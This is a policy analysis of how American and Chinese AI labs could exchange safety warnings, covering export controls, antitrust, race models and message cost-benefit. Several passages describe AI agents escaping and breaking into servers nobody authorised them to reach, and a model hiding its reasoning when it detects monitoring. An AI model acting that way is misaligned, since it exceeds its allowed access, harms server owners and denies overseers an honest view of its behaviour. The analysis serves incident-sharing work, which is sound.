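Travel limits affect how the labs set up a channel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. China's counter-espionage law also lets the authorities bar citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security abroad. Some Chinese safety experts can still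 make the trip, as Concordia AI did when it visited San Francisco in October 2026, but a lab's engineers may not be able to. Two labs that want to exchange signature keys in person should probably meet in China or in a third country.

The caller takes a legal risk as well. Both countries punish unauthorised access to computers, and she admits in her message that her company's agents broke in. The offences generally require intent, which she did not have, but courts have little experience with break-ins that nobody ordered. A prosecutor might ask whether the company had ignored earlier warnings. Until the law is clearer, lawyers may advise staff who signed such messages not to travel to the victim's country, and a Chinese lab would have the same worry about sending its staff to the United States.

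### Antitrust law

American antitrust law bans some agreements between competitors whatever their purpose, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. A warning that AI agents have escaped is easy to defend because it contains no prices, launch dates or business plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

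Antitrust trouble starts when labs go from sharing information to agreeing on what to do. If OpenAI tells Alibaba that agents exploited a certain flaw, Alibaba can still decide on its own how to respond. But if they agree that neither will release a new agent until both have fixed the flaw, a court could treat this as two competitors agreeing to limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of collaboration ranging from incident sharing and joint tests to an agreed pause in development, which carries the most legal risk. Felstead adds that fear of an investigation can deter labs even when they would win in court. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what the law permits.

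Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since gone further and proposed that the US government consider an exemption for safety cooperation. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said none was needed, according to the Greek technology outlet Infocom. They may have had different activities in mind. Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, and lawyers quoted in the debate thought an agreement to do that might restrict output. Lehane was describing OpenAI's existing safety work with Anthropic and Google, though he gave no details. The case for an exemption is weaker for warnings than for anything that delays a product. Paying subscribers have sued over the labs' public calls to slow down, so a company may have to defend itself in court even before anyone signs an agreement.

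Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, warned that the leading labs could use calls for stricter safety to set the rules for everyone else and keep their lead. Excluding his company from a channel for urgent warnings would support his argument, so the labs should open the channel to any frontier developer that meets published conditions.

An antitrust exemption from Congress might not cover calls to Chinese labs. The Senate bill concerns warnings among American labs and treats Chinese companies as a source of threats. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also applies to agreements made abroad if they restrict competition in China. It can exempt cooperation that advances research, sets common standards or serves the public interest. But an American and a Chinese lab that wanted to be certain a joint pause was legal would need confirmation from both governments.

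### Accusations, bans and suspicion

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", and China rejected the accusation as "groundless", as reported in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The claim about Beijing's awareness is harder for a lab to check than the claim of copying, because a lab can search its own records for suspicious accounts but cannot see what Chinese officials knew.

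The accusation does not forbid an American lab from calling any of the six companies. But it makes reciprocal testing look worse, because the American lab would be giving a company the same material that three agencies had accused that company of taking. A warning about escaped agents avoids this problem because it gives the Chinese lab no answers to train on.

Company rules can be stricter than the law. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. Under that policy, Alibaba's staff in Singapore cannot use Claude to check whether a jailbreak they found in Qwen also works on Claude. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China either, and Alibaba has banned Claude internally. Two labs could waive these rules for a few named testers without a change in the law, but an American executive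 would still have to explain why Alibaba had received an account.

A suspected link to China can damage an executive's career. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of evading chip controls. American media had spent weeks on espionage allegations against a former Megaspeed executive, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, and the Chinese foreign ministry called them a smear. When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, its board said that his return "poses no national security risk". The case was about chips, not safety warnings, but a lab's chief executive will remember it when the head of security asks for permission to contact a lab in Hangzhou.

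A Chinese company can also remain under suspicion after it wins in court. In June the Pentagon named Alibaba among companies that it said supported the Chinese military. A federal judge ruled for Alibaba in late October and blocked some of the restrictions. The Commerce Department then listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary on separate grounds. An American lab that had waited for the ruling before contacting Alibaba would have had less than a month before the new listing.

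### How the governments could make room

BIS could write a licence exception for safety messages, a general permission that would spare labs from applying during an emergency. Its treatment of standards work is a good precedent. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could attend standards meetings where Huawei was present. BIS relaxed the rules in 2020, and that change grew into today's exclusion for standards work. A safety exception could let labs send any frontier lab, including Z.ai, incident forms, signs of an attack and instructions for containing an agent, but not weights, training methods or working attack code. Officials would want to make sure that labs could not relabel ordinary technical help as a warning.

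Even without a new exception, a lab can ask BIS for advice about a blank form. Only BIS decides what its regulations cover, but an answer can take weeks, so the lab should ask before an emergency. On antitrust, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter, in which it says whether it intends to challenge conduct that companies have described to it, but the letter doesn't stop private lawsuits.

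In China, the equivalent is prior consent. A ministry could approve the form's fields, name the desk that may answer foreign labs and confirm in writing that an approved reply does not count as illegally providing data or intelligence. This would protect an engineer much better than a lawyer's opinion. But the ministry could withdraw its consent in a crisis, and security officials might not feel bound by another department's promise. The two governments could exchange such permissions through the incident channel they agreed on in September, so that each would know which calls the other had allowed.

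Of the ways a lab can share safety information, publishing requires the least permission. Published work is outside the American regulations even if Z.ai's engineers use it. The Center for American Progress proposes that both governments commit to publishing their latest research on alignment and on keeping control of AI systems. But attackers can also read what is published, so publishing suits general lessons better than details of an unfixed flaw.

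The table shows the likely legal position in December 2026 if neither government changes its rules. The American columns assume an American lab is the sender, and the last column assumes a Chinese lab is.

| Message | To an unlisted lab such as DeepSeek | To Z.ai, on the Entity List | From a Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Free | Free | Usually lawful, if it contains no secrets, important data or undisclosed flaws |
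| Incident notice | Probably free, because times and addresses are not technology | Probably free, if it contains no technology | Risky if it identifies a sensitive victim; prior consent advisable |
| Signs of an attack | Probably free; attack code depends on the exception for incident response | Addresses probably free; technology or code needs a licence | Usually lawful for a company's own servers; an undisclosed flaw may go only to the product's maker |
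| Test results | Free if meant for publication; private scores usually need no licence | Private results need a licence if they reveal technology | Usually lawful for a company's own model; risky if they concern national security |
| Test questions | Harmless ones usually need no licence; weapons questions may need one | Private questions that contain technology need a licence | Harmless ones usually lawful; weapons questions may need a licence |
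| Mitigation code | Free if published; private code usually needs no licence | Private code needs a licence, probably refused | May need a technology-export licence unless already public |
| Weights | Free if published; for closed weights, lawyers dispute how far Commerce's powers reach | Closed weights probably need a licence, which officials would presume to refuse | Published weights already circulate; unpublished ones may need a licence |

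## Whether safety exchange helps the rival or speeds the race

Even when the law allows a message, a lab may have good reasons not to send it. American critics fear that safety exchange gives China useful technology, or a chance to stall while appearing responsible. Chinese critics suspect that Americans talk about safety in order to slow China down. There is also a theoretical worry that both sides will take more risks if they know more about each other.

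### Locks, seat belts and brakes

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). An accidental launch would have threatened both countries, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

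The United States later declined to share the locks with Pakistan. American officials feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to launch, raising the overall risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. The concern, shared by the Chinese strategists who distrust hotlines, is that safety measures encourage risk-taking, as seat belts and brakes encourage a driver to go faster. If Chinese organisations could control their AI better, they might use it in military and other critical systems, where it could still fail.

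Safety work can also improve a rival's models directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This works for whatever values the raters hold, including Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model breaks into computers can help a developer train a model to do it better. Safety research on the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese labs with limited access to advanced chips.

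Chinese researchers may well discover most of these techniques by themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if progress at the leading labs speeds up. If the American lead is about four months, as Mozilla estimated in September, a technique that saves a Chinese lab one month shortens that lead by a quarter.

Nuclear history gives some support to both positions. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recounts that the Soviet Union promised to help China build a bomb but ended its help when the two countries fell out in the late 1950s. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thinks the break helped China by forcing it to rely on its own scientists. He also disputes the common American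 view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through imitation and theft.

In his account, cooperation with the United States gave China a modern nuclear regulator and better security for its nuclear materials. But over the same decades, China became a leader in nuclear power and began to catch up with the United States as a nuclear weapons state. Cooperation may also have contributed to these advances, even if theft did not explain them.

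The early visits show how hard it is to know who is listening. When ten Chinese energy experts came to Los Alamos in June 1979, their hosts showed them solar and geothermal projects and kept them away from anything secret. But at a dinner in Washington five months earlier, the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, had chatted with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang without realising that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

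The dinner led to an invitation to China, and on a later trip Agnew visited the Lop Nur nuclear test site and brought home rock samples that American scientists wanted for their seismic work. Both sides learned something from the exchange. An American lab that calls a contact in Hangzhou today may know just as little about the contact's other work, so it should send only what it would let a Chinese weapons designer read.

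The argument that a rival will find things out anyway is more persuasive for techniques than for hazards. A Chinese lab that discovers a training technique late loses some time, but a lab that doesn't know agents can escape through a shared software tool may find out only after the agents have broken into an American hospital.

RAND recommends that the US government discuss risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting with Chinese experts, but not technical secrets. It argues that earlier contact between specialists helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate on nuclear weapon locks, while a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Americans might also learn from the Chinese side, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. Labs could make the same distinction. The dual-use objection is a good reason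 to keep training methods and sensitive tests out of a channel, but not to withhold a warning about escaped agents.

### Which areas carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of technical cooperation, which could involve governments, companies or academics. For each, they consider whether cooperation would advance the most capable models everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a malicious partner a chance to do harm. The table summarizes their answers.

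| Area | Advances all models | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system | Unlikely | Mostly avoidable, if the parties check only agreed claims | Possible, since inspectors may see hardware and security | Hidden backdoors in the checking tools |
| Protocols: shared procedures and standards | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable, if the parties skip sensitive topics | No direct harm, but participants may bend a standard in their own favour |
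| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Possible, though perhaps only slightly | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power; backdoors |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Unlikely to do so directly | Possible, through techniques that bring out a model's best performance | Likely for cyber tests, avoidable for tests of bias | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

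They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out the latter two. They compare only the risks and leave the benefits to later research, so a low-risk area might still not be worth pursuing.

Evaluations are difficult partly because testers try to find out the most a model can do. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. This instruction helps testers, but some developers have also built it into their reasoning models. A lab that explains how it brought out a model's hidden abilities may therefore help a rival build a better product. Reciprocal testing carries this risk. The guarded machine described earlier carries a different one, because shared infrastructure could contain a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification software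 in public and rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and two labs could do the same with the guarded machine's software.

The incident form is safer. Bucknall and colleagues count a common definition of an AI incident as a protocol, and protocols carry little risk because they mostly contain what all the parties already know. A lab can therefore agree on the form's eight fields with a Chinese rival at little risk. It still has to check what it writes in them, because a completed form contains new information, which may include what the lab's models can do.

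### What rivals learn about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how information can make a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

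A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities of up to 2, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Each expects to win half the time. If one team lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about 0.005. But it also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Cutting safety gains it nothing, so both teams stay at complete safety.

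If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half that capability. Weak teams take large risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. If the teams know both capabilities, their choices depend on the gap between them. The weaker team can drop all its precautions, because a disaster is no worse for it than defeat. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety level to no more than the gap.

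| What the teams know | Disaster risk with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 | Disaster risk with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.4 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

In the close race the gap is 0.2, so the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.2 without falling behind. In the uneven race the gap is 1.1, and the leader can take every precaution and still win. Knowing the rival's capability therefore makes the close race much more dangerous and the uneven one safe. With these settings, the added danger in the close race outweighs the benefit in the uneven one on average.

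Other settings can reverse the result. If capabilities go up to only 1 and enmity falls to 0.5, the average risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they also know their rival's. With five teams and the original settings, the risk is about 67 percent whether or not teams know their rivals' capabilities. The five-team result matters here because more than five American and Chinese labs are competing.

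The model also assumes that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number called decisiveness determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77 percent at 6 and 88 percent at 10. In one of the paper's simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge above a decisiveness of about 6, and safer below it. When a small lead rarely settles the race, a state gains little by neglecting safety, and one that sees it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

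Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 gave Americans accurate information that sped up the race, by showing that the Soviets were slightly ahead. The United States accelerated its satellite programme, failed once and reached orbit four months after Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

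American and Chinese labs are close rivals, so by these models they should be careful about revealing how capable they are. But public rankings and open weights already show much of what each side can do, so a channel would mainly add knowledge about unreleased systems. The hardest thing to judge is how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state may cut corners if it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if the state itself does not. A Chinese founder who believes runaway self-improvement is a long way off might still hurry if he thinks American labs expect it soon.

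In both models, information means knowledge of capabilities, and neither model includes messages that explain how something went wrong. If a lab warns a rival that its agents used a shared tool to get onto the internet, the rival can close the same hole. But if the lab adds that its next model breaks into nine out of ten test networks, it also reveals its progress, and the rival may rush to catch up.

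News of a hazard could make the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take more precautions when they expect a disaster to do more damage, and a convincing account of an accident might raise that expectation. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser's tests can cause harm too, because each side then benefits less from its own caution. That kind of race is closer to AI in 2026 than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster. A trailing lab can cause an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model, so it is worth sending a warning that helps the lab avoid one.

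Helping a trailing lab catch up is riskier. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Technical help that closes the gap could therefore lead the laggard to deploy the technology sooner.

Reporting an incident can reveal both a hazard and a lab's progress, as any notice of the July attack would have done. If the victim is about to go public anyway, a private warning reveals little more. If nobody outside the lab knows, the lab can first send advice, such as checking shared tools and replacing exposed keys, and withhold evidence of its model's skill unless the rival needs it to act. The race models are a good reason to edit such messages, but they don't show that a lab should keep quiet about hazards.

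### A rival that lies, stalls or bargains

A lab could lie through the channel to slow a competitor. For example, it might claim that a promising training method had made its agents uncontrollable, hoping the other lab would abandon the method. The receiving lab can protect itself by running a small test before it changes its plans. Khrushchev's boast also shows that a lie about capability can backfire.

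Lying by omission is harder to catch. A lab in either country might honestly report several minor incidents and hide a serious escape. The receiving lab is then no worse off than without a channel, unless it has started to treat silence as proof that nothing has happened. Both labs should therefore monitor their own systems as closely as they would if the channel didn't exist.

The 2015 agreement between the two governments on cyber theft had a different weakness, which was that it depended on intent. Each promised not to steal trade secrets online with the intent of helping its companies compete. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and notes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. An incident form can avoid most of this problem by focusing on facts the receiver can check. For example, a Chinese lab can search its logs for a server name, even though it can't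 confirm that nobody in San Francisco ordered an intrusion.

Stalling is a more serious objection to negotiations than to warnings. As Kimmel recounts, American hawks observe that China has an incentive to concede very little and that long talks preserve the status quo, which often suits Beijing. Either government may also want an announcement that makes it look responsible. But a lab doesn't have to wait for a rival to send something first. The United States shared its lock designs because it also benefited from fewer accidental launches. Similarly, the San Francisco lab benefits from telling the owner of a Chinese server about its escaped agents, even if no Chinese lab has ever sent it a warning. It can still insist on reciprocity for lessons reports and test methods. It might send one report, wait three months for one in return, and stop if nothing comes.

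A rival may also demand concessions in return for cooperating on safety. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). Singer argues that Washington should reject any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments. He still wants the governments to discuss how to test models, with advice from AI companies, but would keep sensitive knowledge about subjects such as biology out of the talks.

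Such bargains have more support in theory. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of technology competition, describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. It finds that rivals can sometimes reduce risk this way without anyone to enforce the pact. But the leader has to be able to tell whether the laggard is keeping its promise. A Chinese commitment to safer testing inside a lab would be hard to check from outside, and the United States could not easily take back chips it had already delivered.

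Companies are less exposed to this kind of bargaining because they can't change export controls. Kimmel would leave such disputes to the economic talks, but the two governments now discuss AI in those same talks, so their officials will find the subjects hard to separate. A Chinese lab could still ask for access to an American model in return for answering emergency calls. The American lab should refuse, because the Chinese lab could demand more during an emergency.

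A dishonest or passive rival makes a channel less useful, but makes it dangerous only if a lab relies on the channel for reassurance or gives up something valuable in the hope that the rival will reciprocate.

### The suspicion of an American trap

Chinese suspicion of American safety proposals predates AI. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology under strict controls. According to Hecker, Mao Zedong considered it hypocritical, imperialist propaganda. The People's Republic joined the International Atomic Energy Agency only in 1984, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1992. Suspicion doesn't explain the whole delay, because the People's Republic had no seat at the United Nations until 1971.

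Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made the modern version of the argument in May 2026, when she said China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US" (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). She also warned that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security threats.

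The suspicion has some basis. Bucknall and colleagues note that American chip controls are explicitly meant to preserve an American advantage in AI. Some American safety proposals would also ask a lot of China. Kimmel describes one that would require both countries to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing may see this as a covert attempt to contain China. He compares Beijing's position on AI to its position on nuclear weapons, where it appears to be seeking parity before it negotiates limits.

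Xiao shares part of the complaint. She writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions. But she criticises Beijing for not publishing clear objectives for the dialogue, which has let the United States shape much of the agenda. On her account, China could avoid the American-defined frameworks Cai describes partly by proposing its own.

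She suggests starting with emergency contacts between government agencies. She would also connect officials more closely with technical experts, since the officials have the authority but much of the expertise is in companies and universities. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, and to let researchers meet online or in third countries without fear that attending will make later travel harder.

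Statements by other Chinese experts suggest that people in both countries worry about uncontrollable AI. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, wants the two countries to assess the risk of losing control of AI agents. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, warned that such a loss could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. These experts don't set government policy, but China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has also urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

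Cai, too, would accept an exchange of incident reports and testing methods if it were reciprocal, limited to serious risks and open to the Global South. Two labs could meet most of these conditions by drafting the incident form together, applying the same triggers to both sides and letting frontier labs from other countries join.

In the United States, RAND worries that safety technology will help China deploy AI faster, while Chinese critics worry that safety rules will slow China down. Both could be right, because techniques can speed up a lab and restrictions can slow it down. But neither objection is a good reason to withhold a list of server addresses with advice to check the logs, because that is neither a technique nor a restriction.

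However, if Beijing suspects a trap, it can close a channel by ordering its labs not to answer, even if the suspicion is wrong. Washington can do the same if it decides that every call leaks technology. A lab can answer the other objections by changing what it sends, but that won't get around a ban. It can make a ban less likely by never using the channel to ask a rival to slow down, and by leaving disputes over chips and distillation to the two governments.

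## The smallest exchange that would still reduce catastrophic risk

A lab that wants to warn a rival without helping it compete has to decide which messages are worth sending. It can compare them by estimating five things about each type of message:

- the chance that the event will happen
- the chance that the receiver would not otherwise learn of it in time
- the chance that the receiver will do something useful with the message
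- the harm that this would avert
- the expected cost of leakage, meaning whatever the rival, its government or a thief could gain from the message

To get the net value, the lab multiplies the three chances by the harm averted and subtracts the expected cost of leakage.

### Two messages compared

In one hypothetical exchange, an American lab warns a Chinese lab that its own AI agents have broken into Chinese servers. In a second, the American lab explains how it brings out a model's full hacking ability, so that the Chinese lab won't publish the weights of a model whose ability it has underestimated.

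| | Warning about escaped agents | Method for bringing out hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event in a year | 10% | 20% |
| Chance the receiver would not learn in time | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of useful action | 40% | 50% |
| Harm averted | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected benefit | $20 million | $30 million |
| Expected cost of leakage | $1 million | $50 million |
| Net value | $19 million | −$20 million |

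The method has the larger expected benefit, but the lab should not share it. The rival can use the method from the day it arrives, even if the rival never comes close to a dangerous release. The lab sends the warning only after an escape, so it loses $10 million to leakage in only one year out of ten.

Once agents have escaped, the warning has an expected benefit of $200 million (0.5 × 0.4 × $1 billion) and a leakage cost of $10 million, so it is worth sending regardless of how likely the escape was. The probability of an escape matters only when the labs decide whether to staff their duty desks. If two desks together cost $4 million a year, they are worth the money as long as that probability is above about 2 percent a year.

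The value of the warning depends most on the chance that it leads to useful action. If that chance falls below 2 percent, for example because the message goes to a mailbox nobody reads, the warning costs more than it is worth. The value of sharing the method depends mainly on leakage. If the lab describes only the general design of its tests, the benefit halves to $15 million but the loss from leakage falls to $5 million, so the net value rises to $10 million.

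Sheehan (2026) offers a simpler rule in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". The rule is right to compare the safety gain with the capability gain, but there is no agreed way to measure safety in percentages, and the rule doesn't account for whether the rival would have found the technique anyway.

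A lab's interest can also differ from everyone else's, because the lab bears most of the loss from leaked information while other people suffer most of the harm from an incident. If the lab counts only a twentieth of that harm as its own loss, the benefit it sees in sending a warning after an escape drops from $200 million to $10 million, which is no more than the loss from leakage. Labs should therefore agree on when to send a warning before an incident gives them a reason to hide it.

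The estimates become less reliable when the harm is a catastrophe. If a lab puts the harm at $10 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of averting it is worth $10 million, so almost any message looks worth sending. But leakage could also contribute to a catastrophe if a rival learns a better attack method, so the lab has to weigh that risk against the chance of averting one.

### Four scenarios

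If an American lab's agents get loose on servers in China, the owner may not notice for months, or may notice without knowing whose agents they are. Australians learned only in September 2026 about an intrusion that OpenAI's agent had made in June. The most valuable thing the American lab could tell a Chinese lab is that the agents are its own, that nobody ordered the intrusion, and how to recognise them. The Chinese lab would learn that its rival's agents can break into servers, but it might have learned that from the damage anyway. But the message would be hard to act on, because the receiving lab rarely owns the servers. Alibaba has a cloud business and runs a model-hosting platform, so it is probably better placed to find the owner than DeepSeek.

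In another case, criminals steal the weights of a closed model that can carry out cyberattacks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that documents from both countries stress the importance of preventing such theft. Several Chinese labs raised the possibility in an industry report as early as 2021. Thieves need many chips to run a frontier model, so they may try to rent them from a cloud company. The lab should report the theft and explain how to recognise the stolen copy. A digital fingerprint of the files won't be enough, because the thieves can change it by altering a single weight. If they sell access to the model, it would be more useful to share a few harmless questions that the model answers in an unusual way.

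A warning about stolen weights reveals more than a warning about escaped agents, because a rival learns that weights it would like to study are in circulation. The sender should not reveal where the thieves are offering them. If the evidence points to a government, the warning should go through the government channel, since the receiving lab's own government might be the thief. Labs can also make theft less likely. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights without revealing their own defences.

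When many models share a weakness, the sender should tell each lab that its model probably has it and ask who is ready to test for it. The warning's value depends on whether the lab can still fix the weakness. For Kimi K3, a warning would have been most useful in the 11 days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights.

The last scenario is a warning sign in training, such as a model that hides its reasoning when it detects that it is being monitored. No outsider is in danger yet, and a rival may be months away from seeing the same behaviour. The most useful message describes the behaviour and a simple test for it, but not the training method that produced it. Bucknall and colleagues think it is less risky for rivals to cooperate on evaluating systems that monitor and control AI than on evaluating the models themselves. A private message adds little if the lab publishes the finding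 promptly.

| Scenario | The message that matters | What decides its value | Is a private message needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents loose across borders | They are ours, and this is how to recognise them | Whether the receiver can reach the servers' owner | Yes |
| Weights stolen by criminals | A copy is loose, and this is how to recognise it | Whether the receiver can stop someone from running it | Yes |
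| A weakness many models share | Your model probably fails in this way; who can test it? | Whether the receiver can still fix it | Yes, until the fix |
| A warning sign in training | The behaviour, and a simple test for it | Whether the sender publishes promptly | Usually not |

### What the modest proposals have in common

Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and binding agreements would be a bonus. Their governments would share some information about new threats and about how to detect and limit dangerous capabilities, and Track II dialogues would cover less sensitive subjects. Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from China, because its regulators have spent four years registering and testing models.

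MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal for Brookings is similar. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They published it on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers. Their list has no separate item for escaped agents, but the proposal does include techniques for keeping models inside safe environments.

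Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. They found strong overlap on reliability and on telling users how systems work, and moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and adversarial testing. They recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, while standards bodies discuss ordinary product safety.

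| Proposal | Who would talk | Urgent contact |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Governments, with Track II for less sensitive subjects | No separate arrangement |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Technical experts in government agencies | Perhaps, between scheduled meetings |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Governments, standards bodies, industry groups and Track II, each on different subjects | No separate arrangement |

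All three proposals start with dangers that both countries recognise and would have the two countries compare ways of testing for them. None depends on a treaty, and all leave the most sensitive subjects to governments. Sheehan and the Brookings proposal also rule out trading safety measures for chips. Sheehan argues that a government won't do the sustained work that safety measures require if it adopts them as a half-hearted concession. Chips may be hard to keep out of the talks, however. In the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), the analyst Daniel Remler predicts that Chinese officials "will certainly bring them up".

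The survey is weaker evidence than its number of documents suggests. Siddiqui and colleagues collected them in April 2024, and the American side relies heavily on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since rescinded. Only three documents came from American labs, compared with 13 from Chinese companies. The researchers also caution that common ground doesn't necessarily show where dialogue would be most valuable.

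They found only weak overlap between American and Chinese documents on information disclosure, which is the purpose of a channel, but officials and companies wrote those documents for audiences at home, not for foreign rivals. They also found that a Chinese state think tank classed hazardous chemicals as a content problem, alongside gambling and pornography, while American documents focused more on how much extra help a model gives someone trying to build a weapon. A lab that sends a warning about chemical weapons should therefore explain what the model adds to what people can already find online. Otherwise, the receiver may just block a few words.

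Scheduled meetings work well for discussing a warning sign in training, but they are too slow for escaped agents. The Brookings proposal comes closest to covering emergencies. It suggests that the governments might commit to contacting each other between meetings in urgent cases. But the governments depend on the labs for the facts, and Lee and Hedlin argue that labs in neither country now provide the information an incident channel would need. In the United States, two federal bills on reporting have stalled, and the government's main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

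Chinese officials have more power over companies but are also short of technical information. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (Delo, 2026), the Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's article, notes that many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes. These institutes cannot make companies open their most advanced models or internal logs. So whichever line is used, a warning will usually have to start with a lab that volunteers it.

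### Why not simply publish?

If labs published everything useful for safety, they might not need a private channel. A public notice also reaches hospitals, hosting companies and labs that would never join one. Publishing would build on existing collaboration, too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the United States' main foreign partner on AI safety papers.

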